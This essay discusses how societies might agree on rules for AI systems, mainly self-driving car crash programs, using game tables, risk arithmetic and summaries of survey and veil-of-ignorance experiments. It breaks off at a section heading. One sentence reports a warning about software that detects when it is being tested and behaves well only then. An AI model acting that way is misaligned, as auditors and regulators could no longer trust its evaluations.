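# How people can agree on how AI systems should behave

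## Why machines need shared rules, and why agreement is not enough

AI systems act on behalf of some people, and other people are affected by what they do. A self-driving car carries its passenger past pedestrians and cyclists. Software at a transplant programme ranks patients waiting for a kidney, and a chatbot answers millions of users within limits its developer has chosen. Someone has to choose the rules these systems follow, and the people affected often want different rules. Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers have looked for ways to choose such rules collectively. Many of their methods start with preference data, which are records of people's judgments about what a machine should do. An aggregation procedure then combines these preferences into a single decision or rule.

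Agreeing on a rule does not ensure that people will follow it. A person can sincerely think that every self-driving car should spare the greater number of lives, and still be safer in a car that spares its passenger. Preference data might help people choose a rule without helping them comply with it, so evidence about which rule people choose does not show whether they will follow it.

### Deciding before the event

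A driver whose brakes fail has about a second to act, so her response is hardly a policy. The engineers of a self-driving car have years to decide how it should respond, and they cannot leave the question open. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) observe in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that the program needs a rule for crashes in which someone is bound to be harmed, even if no such crash ever happens. With millions of cars on the road, though, even very unlikely crashes will happen. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, see this as an opportunity, because engineers can program a car to do what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what a frightened driver does on impulse.

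The same program then runs in every car of the model, so a small choice in its design can have large effects. Awad and colleagues picture a car in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist, where leaving more room on one side shifts risk to the other. A single driver who habitually edges towards the cyclist will most likely never hurt anyone, but the same habit in a million cars would show up in the casualty figures. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, imagine one model whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. They ask whether many buyers would choose the second and whether regulators should step in. Regulators have faced a similar choice over hardware, and many banned bull bars, the rigid grilles on the front of some vehicles, because the grilles did disproportionate harm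 to pedestrians and people in other cars.

Pedestrians cannot choose the software of the cars that pass them, but they bear part of the risk. That is the basic reason why the rules for that software cannot be a private matter between a manufacturer and its customer.

### Cooperation with machines and through them

The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, treats human cooperation with machines and through machines as two topics within one field. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) in Munich published a summary of his December 2020 talk on them. In cooperation with a machine, the machine is the partner. People tend to cooperate less with a bot than with a human, so a company may gain efficiency but lose transparency by hiding that its agent is a bot. In cooperation through machines, people cooperate with each other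 by delegating, which means letting a machine they have programmed, instructed or chosen act on their behalf. The question is whether they can do this in a way that leaves all of them better off. According to the IEAI summary, Rahwan's diagnosis on this second topic was that people largely agree on the principles but are not always willing to comply with them.

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) calls an agreement of this kind an algorithmic social contract, a pact between people, mediated by machines. He builds on an older engineering idea, the "human in the loop", an operator who supervises an automated system and corrects it. The standard example is a pilot watching over an autopilot, which works because everyone aboard wants the plane to land safely. When an algorithm steers millions of cars or filters the news for a whole country, an expert supervisor's competence is not enough,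 because the people affected want different things. Rahwan says such systems need a "society in the loop", which he defines as a human in the loop plus a social contract.

The contract has to settle how society trades one value against another, such as security against privacy, and who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Rahwan compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end all road deaths but also all driving, so regulators look for a compromise the public can accept. Such tradeoffs are harder to see in software. Awad and colleagues give a case in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce total deaths from 100 to 20, so the aim of saving as many lives as possible gives no reason to prefer either one. The choice depends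 on how the deaths should be distributed, and a regulator could learn something about that from preference data.

Rahwan asks for tools to negotiate such terms and to monitor compliance with them. He mostly means compliance by the algorithm, which auditors would assess by feeding it test cases and checking whether its behaviour meets the agreed standard. But an agreement can also fail while every machine works as its makers intended. If people agree on one rule and then buy cars that follow another, auditors will find no fault in the software. The owners, or the makers who serve them, have broken the agreement, and whether they have a motive to do so depends on the structure of their situation.

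### Coordination, with and without a favourite

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) separates situations of pure common interest from situations of mixed motives, which raise problems of trust, deception and commitment. Conventions about which side of the road to drive on, which the paper lists among the things a self-driving car must know, belong to the first kind. The table below shows the payoffs when two drivers meet on a road. Each cell gives driver A's payoff, then driver B's, with 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision.

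| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem. Everyone gains from following the same rule, and once it is settled, nobody gains by breaking it alone. Either side works, as long as drivers know which one the others will choose. After that, they don't need police to enforce the rule, because anyone who breaks it drives into oncoming traffic.

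Suppose cars from two makers could save fuel by driving close together in a convoy, but only if they used the same protocol to signal braking. Each maker has developed its own protocol and would find it costly to switch.

| | Maker B uses protocol 1 | Maker B uses protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker A uses protocol 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Maker A uses protocol 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both makers prefer either shared protocol to none, so this is still a coordination problem, but now they disagree about which protocol to choose and may haggle for years. Once they have settled on protocol 1, though, maker B has no reason to defect, because its payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it switched alone.

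In both situations, preference data can provide nearly everything needed. A published survey can show which rule most people favour, and that may be enough to make everybody expect others to follow it, which gives them a reason to follow it too. Where people favour different rules, the data can also show how strongly each side cares, although respondents who know the survey's purpose have some incentive to exaggerate.

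### The worked case: one passenger or ten pedestrians

In a social dilemma, everyone is better off if all follow a rule than if none do, yet each person gains by breaking it. A self-driving car crash can pose this kind of dilemma, which is easy to check with invented numbers.

In one thought experiment, everyone in a very large population owns one car, rides in it alone and spends the same amount of time on foot. Each year every car has a small chance *p* of facing a crash in which either its passenger or ten pedestrians must die. The car can be programmed with one of two rules. A casualty-minimising rule, which many writers call "utilitarian", makes the car save the greater number, even if its own passenger dies. A self-protective rule makes the car protect its own passenger, whatever happens to others.

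If every car minimises casualties, no pedestrian dies in these crashes, and each person's only risk is the yearly chance *p* that their own car sacrifices them. If every car is self-protective, passengers are safe, but each car has a yearly chance *p* of killing ten pedestrians. Since there are as many cars as people, each person's yearly risk is 10*p*. A person with the only self-protective car faces no risk as a passenger and almost no risk on foot, because all the other cars spare pedestrians. A person with the only car that minimises casualties faces a risk of *p* as a passenger and 10*p* on foot.

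| Yearly risk of death for one person | All other cars minimise casualties | All other cars are self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car minimises casualties** | *p* | 11*p* |
| **Own car is self-protective** | about 0 | 10*p* |

The self-protective car reduces its owner's risk from *p* to about 0 in the left column and from 11*p* to 10*p* in the right, a reduction of *p* in both. The reduction is the same if only a share *s* of the other cars is self-protective, because a person's risk on foot is then 10*ps* whichever car they own, and a casualty-minimising car adds *p* to it. Self-protection is therefore the better choice whatever others do. Since everyone can work this out, everyone chooses a self-protective car and faces a risk of 10*p*, ten times the risk they would face if all complied.

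With *p* at one in a million and a population of 50 million, 50 people die a year if everyone complies and 500 if no one does. Nothing naturally stops the shift from the first outcome to the second. The first people to switch to self-protective cars are safer. But once more than a tenth of the cars are self-protective, 10*ps* exceeds *p*, and even the people in those cars face a higher risk than they would under the agreement. This doesn't change any individual's decision, because switching back alone would add another *p* to their risk.

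The same person can therefore honestly give two different answers. Asked to vote on a rule for all cars, she compares *p* with 10*p* and votes for minimising casualties. When she buys a car, she is choosing only that one, and the self-protective car is safer for her by *p*. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants likewise approved of casualty-minimising cars for others but preferred to ride in self-protective ones. Polling more people, or recording their votes more carefully, doesn't change a buyer's reason to choose the self-protective car.

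The argument so far assumes that everyone is equally exposed on foot. If exposure varies, some people may not face a social dilemma at all. Somebody who never walks anywhere faces a risk of *p* if all cars minimise casualties and no risk if all cars are self-protective. The common rule only makes this person worse off, so refusing it is not free-riding on an arrangement that also serves them. This person simply has a conflict of interest with everyone else. More generally, somebody with a fraction *a* of the average exposure on foot faces a risk of 10*ap* when all cars are self-protective, and so gains from the common rule only if *a* is greater than one tenth. A pedestrian who owns no car gains the full 10*p* from the rule and has no car to break it with.

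These people have different reasons to accept or resist a policy. Someone in a social dilemma wants assurance that others will comply. The person who never walks wants compensation or has to be overruled, though she might accept the rule as fair. Rahwan mentions a proposal based on fairness by the philosopher Derek Leben, who would program cars to make the choices that rational people would make if they did not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Someone behind that "veil of ignorance" cannot know that she never walks. Once she does know, the argument may persuade her that the rule is fair, but it gives her no self-interested reason to obey it.

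### How people might keep to a rule

The most direct remedy is enforcement. A state can ban the sale of self-protective cars, which deletes the bottom row of the table, or attach a penalty that outweighs the saving of *p*. Bonnefon and colleagues compare such a law with compulsory vaccination before school and with environmental regulation, where governments also restrain individuals for a common benefit. People in the worked example have good reason to welcome such a law, since each would rather have everyone bound than no one. Enforcement does not always need a state. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily even when punishing cost them money and brought them nothing, and that free riders who fell further short of the group's standard were punished more.

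Offences can be punished only if someone can detect them. A self-protective program looks like any other until the rare crash in which it matters. Awad and colleagues add that intelligent machines are often opaque even to their programmers and may keep changing as they learn. Rahwan warns of software that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then, as the "defeat devices" in some cars did during emissions tests. The ethical opt-out is a further limit, because people who reject a machine's ethics can refuse to use it, though they then lose its benefits. Legislators can use preference data to learn whether most people accept the rule and, separately, whether they accept making it compulsory. A law with majority support on both questions should meet less resistance, but the data don't make violations visible or reduce the size of the penalty needed.

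A second remedy is a commitment device, which is anything that fixes a person's future action in advance so that they can't change it when tempted. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car will make room only if the first can credibly promise to move on and not stay in its lane, so both gain from such a promise. They list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as possible devices. A program written in advance seems ideal because it removes any temptation at the moment of the crash, and experimenters have tested whether people who let machines act for them cooperate more. In the worked example, however, the temptation comes earlier, when people choose the car, and an owner who can change the setting later is not committed.

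It is also not enough for one person to be bound, because anyone who commits alone to minimising casualties moves to the worst cell of the table, at 11*p*. The commitment has to depend on the commitments of others, for instance through a contract that takes effect only when everybody has signed. Every signature is then decisive, so anyone who gains from the rule does better by signing. But one person who never walks can block the contract by refusing to sign. If the threshold is instead 90 per cent, a single signature in a large population almost never decides whether the contract takes effect, and it is again better to stay out while others sign. Preference data could help to draft such a contract by showing which rule would attract signatures and what threshold could be reached, but a survey answer does not commit anyone to sign.

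The third possibility asks less of institutions. Many people are conditional cooperators: they comply if others do, even where complying costs them something. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how common they are with 44 students in Zurich, in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or to put into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. A student who contributed *g* therefore earned

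20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Someone who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and someone who is the only one to contribute everything ends up with 8 if the others give nothing. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the car example.

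Experimenters usually see only one contribution per person and have to guess the motive. Here the students also filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one member of each group whose table counted for real money, while the other three gave a single amount they had already named. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could be giving to build a reputation. Thirteen of the 44, about 30 per cent, entered zero on every line. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and another six raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them. Only four matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than they expected the rest to give, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias.

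That bias lowers contributions over time. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the measurement with 140 students and found 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, and guessed what the others would contribute before learning the result of each round. Contributions fell in all six sessions. The analysis shows that they would decline even without free riders, as long as people match others only in part. For example, if everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens is down to little more than one by the tenth round.

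Applying these shares from students with tokens to car buyers is speculative, but it gives a sense of scale. If 30 per cent of cars were self-protective and everybody else complied, the compliant buyers would face a risk of 4*p* and the others 3*p*. Both risks are far lower than 10*p* but well above the *p* of full compliance. The people at 4*p* would also have to accept that the people at 3*p* were safer at their expense.

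Preference data could do most for compliance by influencing conditional cooperators, because they act on beliefs about others, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone who thinks that hardly anyone accepts the casualty-minimising rule will not make a sacrifice for it, and a survey that finds wide acceptance might change her mind. But in the experiments, students overestimated what others would give in almost every round of every session, so accurate information about conduct would probably have lowered contributions. Conditional cooperation also depends on beliefs about what others do, whereas preference data record what they approve of. If a survey finds that nine people in ten endorse a rule, we learn little about how many of them ride in cars that follow it. Even if all nine do, each of the ten would still be safer by *p* in a self-protective car.

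## Surveys on self-driving cars: the rule people praise and the car they would buy

If the worked example is right, the same person will vote for one rule and buy a car that follows another. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in six online surveys between June and November 2015, and *Science* published the results in 2016. The respondents were US residents paid 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they may not represent the American population. Each survey ended with an easy question about the traffic scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong, typically a tenth of the sample. Younger people and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so the analyses adjust for age and sex.

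### Six surveys from 2015

In Study 1, 182 people considered a car that must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Seventy-six per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger, with a margin of error from 69 to 82. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimising casualties, and the median answer was 85. When they predicted how manufacturers would program cars, the median fell to 70, so they expected somewhat less priority for minimising casualties than they thought right.

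Study 2 (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved until it reached about the level of Study 1. Respondents were counting lives rather than simply putting pedestrians first.

The gap between approving and buying appeared in Study 3, where 259 people imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a family member. Having a relative aboard lowered their moral rating of sacrificing the passengers to minimise casualties, but the average stayed above the middle of the scale. They then rated how likely they were to buy each car, from 1 to 100. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 for the casualty-minimising car and 50 for the self-protective one, so the typical respondent was undecided even about the car that would protect their family.

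The 267 people in Study 4 divided 100 points among different programs three times: by how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own. A program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures, so respondents did not object to buying a car that would kill one person to save ten if that person was someone else.

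In a commentary on the surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) describe the scenarios as offering three programs: one that minimises casualties, one that protects the passenger and one that picks at random. If respondents had all three to choose from, 33 points is an even share, so the drop from 50, though clear, looks more like indifference than refusal.

The last two surveys concerned the law. In Study 5 (376 people), either a human driver or a program could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. The median moral rating was 70 for both. Respondents were more willing for the law to require programs to make the sacrifice than to require it of human drivers, but average support stayed below the midpoint of the 0–100 scale in every version. Support was highest for programs that saved ten lives, with a margin of error spanning 33 to 46. In Study 6 (393 people),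 respondents imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child, and rated how likely they were to consider buying a self-driving car with and without a government rule that it minimise casualties. The median likelihood was 21 with the rule and 59 without it.

The worked example does not predict this hostility to a law, because everyone in it gains from a rule that binds all. Respondents may admire the sacrifice without thinking that a state should compel it, just as someone can praise a stranger for running into a burning house but oppose a law requiring it. They may also have compared the regulated car with the one they already drive, rather than with a road full of cars that put their own passengers first. Or they may have answered purely as passengers, because the survey asked them to imagine being in the car. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and later experiments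 have mainly tested the third.

### How a life-saving law could cost lives

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude from Studies 5 and 6 that society may need a law to get casualty-minimising cars onto the road, but that if the law puts people off self-driving cars altogether, they will go on driving themselves. They cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of traffic accidents, so a delay in adopting them could cause more deaths than the rule prevents.

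An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the earlier country of 50 million people and 50 million cars, 10,000 people die on the roads each year while humans drive. Once every car is self-driving, ordinary crashes kill 1,000 a year. As before, crashes in which a car must choose between its passenger and ten pedestrians add 50 deaths if all cars minimise casualties and 500 if all are self-protective. The totals are 1,050 and 1,500, so the law saves 450 lives a year after everyone has switched.

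To keep the sums simple, assume that without the law everyone would switch on the same day, and that with the law everyone switches *T* years later. Let *h* be yearly deaths with human drivers, *s* with self-protective cars and *m* with casualty-minimising cars. Over the *H* years that follow the first date, *sH* people die without the law and *hT* + *m*(*H* − *T*) die with it. The law costs lives on balance if

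*T*(*h* − *m*) > *H*(*s* − *m*).

Over 30 years, the left side is 8,950*T* and the right side is 13,500, so a delay of more than about eighteen months makes the law a net loss. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as two variations show.

| Invented case | Deaths a year, human drivers | Self-protective cars | Casualty-minimising cars | Delay at which the law stops saving lives over 30 years |
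|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,050 | about 18 months |
| Crashes that force a choice are ten times rarer | 10,000 | 1,050 | 1,005 | about 55 days |
| Self-driving cars prevent only a fifth of ordinary deaths | 10,000 | 8,500 | 8,050 | about 7 years |

The paradox therefore arises only if self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, and it becomes more likely the rarer the dilemmas are. Many critics of these thought experiments say that such crashes almost never happen. If they are right, the casualty-minimising rule saves few lives, and it makes little sense to risk even a short delay in adoption for it.

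The same formula applies to people who never switch. If a share *q* of drivers permanently refuses a regulated car and the rest accept one, yearly deaths are *qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*, which exceeds *s* when *q* is greater than (*s* − *m*)/(*h* − *m*). In the first row of the table, this threshold is about 5 per cent.

A fall from 59 to 21 on a scale of likelihood does not show how many drivers would refuse to buy the cars or how many years adoption would be delayed. Bonnefon and colleagues write only that regulation could delay adoption, and they warn that the gap reflects public feeling at the very start of a new issue and may not last. The answers are now more than ten years old.

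Their argument also assumes that the law comes first. A government could let people buy any self-driving car they want and legislate ten years later. In the first row of the table, with no delay in adoption, this would save 9,000 lives over the 30 years compared with having no law. An immediate law that delayed the switch by two years would lead to 4,400 more deaths. Waiting works only if buyers don't put off buying because they expect the law, and if owners used to self-protective cars don't vote it down.

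### The ethical opt-out

In their later chapter on moral psychology, Bonnefon and colleagues extend the paradox to machines that make moral choices in general. Even if ethicists agreed on the best principles for a machine and were right, laypeople who strongly disliked those principles could cancel the machine's benefits through an ethical opt-out. People can refuse to buy a self-driving car or to register as organ donors. Where courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, American voters can elect judges who promise not to use it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the benefits has to find out what people will accept.

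Bonnefon and colleagues argue that a government needs to know the public's preferences whether it means to follow them or to persuade people, by argument or nudging, to give them up. Their case for collecting preference data therefore doesn't depend on the majority being morally right, and they take no side on whether the public should be educated rather than obeyed if the experts are right.

The argument gives people weight in proportion to their power to opt out, a bias the chapter doesn't examine. A buyer can refuse a car, but a pedestrian can't refuse to be hit by it, and a defendant has no say in which judge uses which software. If designers adjust a machine's rules until nobody opts out, they will tend to favour customers over bystanders.

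Persuasion may also work better than the surveys suggest. A buyer who prefers a self-protective car to a casualty-minimising one is serving her own interest, but she probably isn't if she keeps driving herself because the only self-driving cars on sale minimise casualties. These two decisions are easily confused. In the invented country, her yearly risk of dying in an ordinary crash is 200 in a million while humans drive and 20 in a million once all cars drive themselves. Suppose only a tenth of that improvement comes from her own car and the rest from everybody else's. If she alone switched, her risk would still fall by 18 in a million, while the chance that the car would sacrifice her is 1 in a million. If she refuses, she is turning down a safer car because of a rare and vivid way of dying in it. Information could change her mind about that, though it would give her no reason to prefer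 the casualty-minimising car if a self-protective one were also for sale.

Bonnefon and colleagues tested whether the surveys themselves frighten people by making them picture such deaths. They asked 369 Americans, again from Mechanical Turk, how excited, afraid and confident they were about self-driving cars and whether they would choose one. Half read three crash dilemmas before answering, and the other half answered first. Among the 264 who had never heard of the dilemmas, reading them made no detectable difference. Average willingness to choose a self-driving car, on a seven-point scale, plausibly lay between 2.7 and 3.3 in one group and between 2.8 and 3.4 in the other. The evidence for no difference was weakest for excitement, which was slightly lower after the dilemmas. Thinking about such crashes does not seem to put people off much, so the low figure of 21 in Study 6 more likely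 reflects dislike of the rule the government would impose.

### The buyer is also a pedestrian

In a 2017 commentary, Martin, Kusev and colleagues argue that the surveys had respondents view the crash as passengers and never asked them to imagine being pedestrians. People who forget that they also walk will undervalue a car that spares pedestrians. On this view, the gap between the rule people praise and the car they would buy comes from an incomplete question.

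Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the idea in three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, half the participants read a scenario much like the one from 2015, in which the passenger dies if the car swerves and ten pedestrians die if it stays on course. The other half read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In each half, some participants read about a stranger called Sam instead of themselves. Everyone then divided a budget of £50,000 between a car programmed to swerve and a car programmed to stay on course. The table shows how much more they spent, on average, on the car programmed to swerve.

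| Person in the scenario | Only the passenger's role described | Both roles described |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | −£10,040 | £30,027 |
| Sam, a stranger | £10,640 | £32,813 |

Participants who saw themselves only as passengers spent about £20,000 on the casualty-minimising car and £30,000 on the self-protective one. Those who might have been either a passenger or a pedestrian spent about £40,000 and £10,000 respectively. A second experiment, which also included scenarios about an unnamed stranger, gave similar results for scenarios about the participant. Passengers spent £5,973 less on the casualty-minimising car than on the self-protective one, while those who might have been either spent £28,360 more. The casualty-minimising car's lead in moral appropriateness also rose, from 1.2 points to 5.0 on ten-point scales.

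Participants had to spend the whole budget, so they could not show that they wanted neither car. In the third experiment, people therefore rated how willing they were to buy each car and to ride in it. They preferred the self-protective car by about one point on a ten-point scale when they considered only the passenger's role, but preferred the casualty-minimising car by nearly three points when both roles were described. Including a family member in the scenario did not change this pattern for buying or riding.

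Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency disappears once people consider both the passenger's and the pedestrians' positions. They describe their scenario as giving participants even odds of being passenger or pedestrian. A participant would then have a 50 per cent chance of survival whichever car she picked, so self-interest would favour neither car and her choice should reveal what she thinks is right. But participants read only that they could be the passenger or one of ten pedestrians, with no odds given. A reader who assumed she was equally likely to be any of the eleven people would have a ten in eleven chance of being saved by the swerve. Some participants may have picked the swerving car for that reason.

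A bigger problem is that the scenario does not describe a purchase, because a buyer does not have even odds of being in her car or in front of it. She is inside when her own car has to choose, and when she is on foot, the car that might hit her belongs to someone else. As in the worked example, remembering that she also walks gives her almost no reason to change her own car.

The criticism applies more strongly to the surveys on regulation. A law covers every car, so people deciding whether to support it ought to consider the times when they will be on foot. Studies 5 and 6 described the sacrifice from inside one car, so they may have understated how many people would accept a law after considering all its effects, though Martin and colleagues did not ask about laws.

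### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) ran seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. They had people first choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own role, and then judge the situation. For self-driving cars, they asked about policy. Participants imagined an equal chance of being any of ten people, one passenger and nine pedestrians. Their chance of dying was one in ten if the law made the car swerve and nine in ten if it made the car stay on course. After this exercise, people were more likely to favour the policy that saves more lives. The researchers found the same effect in a medical dilemma and in a real donation to one of two charities, and they report that neither probabilistic reasoning nor simply taking another person's perspective explains it.

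In their review *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) object that the exercise told people to answer from pure self-interest and then made the casualty-minimising option the safe one. This is a fair description of the first step, where the answer is little more than arithmetic, but the objection is weaker against the second step, the judgment that followed. The odds are also about right for someone voting on a law for all cars. In the worked example, where a crash involves ten pedestrians, a person is ten times as likely to be one of them as to be the passenger, and a voter should reason with those odds rather than fifty-fifty.

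*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people learn which role they have, which the evidence above doesn't show. In the first study, 239 Italians considered a car with one passenger heading for three pedestrians. They chose among a self-protective program, one that minimised casualties, and one that spread the risk to give the worst-off person a better chance, a principle philosophers call maximin. Participants saw only the chances of survival, at first without labels showing whose they were. Then the labels appeared, but participants still didn't know their own role. Finally, half learned that they were the passenger and half that they were a pedestrian.

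| | Self-protective | Casualty-minimising | Risk-spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 99% | 1% | 42% |
| Pedestrians' chances of survival | 1%, 1%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 38%, 38%, 90% |
| Chosen without labels | 3.8% | 63.6% | 32.6% |
| Chosen with labels, own role unknown | 6.2% | 51.9% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by passengers | 28.3% | 27.5% | 44.2% |
| Chosen by pedestrians | 5.0% | 72.3% | 22.7% |

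Most people chose to minimise casualties while they did not know their role. Once they knew it, 72.3 per cent of pedestrians still did, but only 27.5 per cent of passengers did, even though they had worked through the problem twice from an impartial position just minutes earlier. Many passengers still stopped short of full self-protection. Their most common choice was the risk-spreading program, which gave them a 42 per cent chance of living but put the pedestrians at much greater risk. On average, about two of the four people survive under that program, compared with three under the casualty-minimising one.

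At the end, participants rated the three kinds of car. Overall, they found the casualty-minimising car the most morally acceptable and the most appealing to buy. This agrees with the findings of Martin and colleagues but not with the 2015 surveys. However, half of the participants had just taken the role of pedestrians, and all had spent some time behind a veil of ignorance. Bruno and colleagues suspect that the order in which people learn things affects their judgments.

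The veil experiments are good evidence about which rule people would choose for everyone, and they make the agreement found in Studies 1 and 2 seem more robust. A legislature could use this evidence because it chooses a rule for all cars. But someone buying a car knows she will be its passenger, so the result for Bruno's passengers is the closest to her case.

Martin and colleagues nevertheless recommend that manufacturers present both perspectives when they advertise. That might persuade some buyers by appealing to conscience rather than safety. In the experiments, people who judged the casualty-minimising car more moral also spent more on it. Such buyers accept a small extra risk because they think it is right, perhaps only if others do too.

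### How much the role matters

The effect of a person's role varies a good deal between experiments. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an onlooker and then clicked on one of two pictured outcomes. In the first study, which had one passenger and one pedestrian, 32.4 per cent of people in the passenger's role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 per cent of those in the pedestrian's role. About two thirds of people in the passenger's role therefore chose to sacrifice themselves. Time pressure had a larger effect. People who had to answer within about five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5 per cent of cases, compared with 36.5 per cent for people who had time to think.

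*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) interprets these results as a sign that self-protection has limits. Self-protection played a larger role in the final study by Frank and colleagues. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each made 84 decisions about crashes with varying numbers of victims. With time to think, they sacrificed the pedestrians in 57.9 per cent of cases when they imagined being the passenger and in 43.1 per cent when they imagined being the pedestrian.

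These figures seem at odds with Study 2 of 2015, where only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. In the closest comparison from Frank and colleagues, well over half of the participants chose to do so. Participants in Study 2 judged a written scenario, while those in Frank and colleagues' study chose between two pictures, and this difference in format seems to have shifted the answers more than the imagined role did. A government basing a rule on such data would have to decide which format to trust.

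Frank and colleagues also found that the onlookers in their online studies answered much like the passengers. They suggest this is because most of their participants used cars often. If so, public surveys in a country where most people drive will tend to record the passenger's view even when the question mentions no role. This supports part of the complaint by Martin, Kusev and colleagues.

### From answers to purchases, and from buyers to riders

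All these experimenters recorded what people said they would do with a car. When Bonnefon and colleagues ran their surveys, respondents could not buy a casualty-minimising car, and their answers had no consequences for them. The £50,000 that participants later divided was also imaginary. Huang and colleagues studied a real donation, but choosing between two charities does not require donors to weigh their own safety against anyone else's.

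Stated intentions could mislead in either direction. People like to appear decent, even in an anonymous survey, so real buyers might be more self-protective than respondents admit. The survey may also exaggerate how much buyers care about the car's crash program, because it describes a fatal crash just before asking about buying. A customer in a showroom thinks about price, comfort and range, and may never ask what the car would do in a crash that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening to her that year. In that case, most people would accept whatever program the manufacturer had installed, and the social dilemma would shift to manufacturers, who would have to decide whether to advertise self-protection. To observe the dilemma in a market, a researcher would need two cars with different programs and buyers who know about the difference.

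Robotaxis are driverless taxis that passengers hire by the trip. The company that owns them, rather than the rider, chooses one program for the whole fleet, and a regulator can deal with a few companies more easily than with millions of car owners. If the company has to pay the same compensation for every death, inside the car or outside, killing ten pedestrians costs it ten times as much as killing one passenger. This gives it a financial reason to minimise casualties that no private buyer has. The incentive weakens if the company pays less for pedestrians, for example because courts often find them at fault.

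Competition for riders could bring the dilemma back. A company that promised to put its passengers first might win customers from one that did not, which would put pressure on every company to make the same promise. In the third experiment by Martin and colleagues, participants who saw only the passenger's side were just as self-protective about riding as about buying. Their preference for the self-protective car was 1.27 points for riding and 1.09 for buying. The experiment did not specify that the car was hired, but its results give no sign that people stop caring about the program when they are only passengers.

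Riders can also opt out more easily than buyers. Someone who dislikes the ethical rules a robotaxi follows can take a bus or a human-driven taxi today and still ride in a robotaxi tomorrow, whereas someone who buys a conventional car may keep it for ten years. More people might therefore refuse to ride in self-driving cars than refuse to buy them, but each refusal would delay the benefits for less time.

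Public opinion about the right rule may also change. In one study of 302 people, Frank and colleagues moved the pictured passenger from the front left seat to the back. The car had no steering wheel, so the passenger had no control in either seat. Yet among participants who imagined being the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18.4 to 44.9 per cent. Frank and colleagues think people hold whoever sits in the driver's place partly responsible for what the car does. Robotaxi riders often sit in the back, and if the public sees them as customers rather than drivers, it may be less willing to sacrifice them than respondents were in 2015.

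## Experiments in which people let machines act for them

The surveys on self-driving cars recorded intentions. In other experiments, people programmed, instructed or chose a machine that then acted for them, often with money at stake, and were compared with people who acted for themselves. If delegation made people more willing to follow a shared rule, social dilemmas would matter less as machines took over more decisions. The results are mixed. People programmed simulated cars to save more energy than they saved as drivers, and some groups put more into a common account through software than by hand. But people were much less honest when they let a machine report their winnings.

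### Programming a car or driving it

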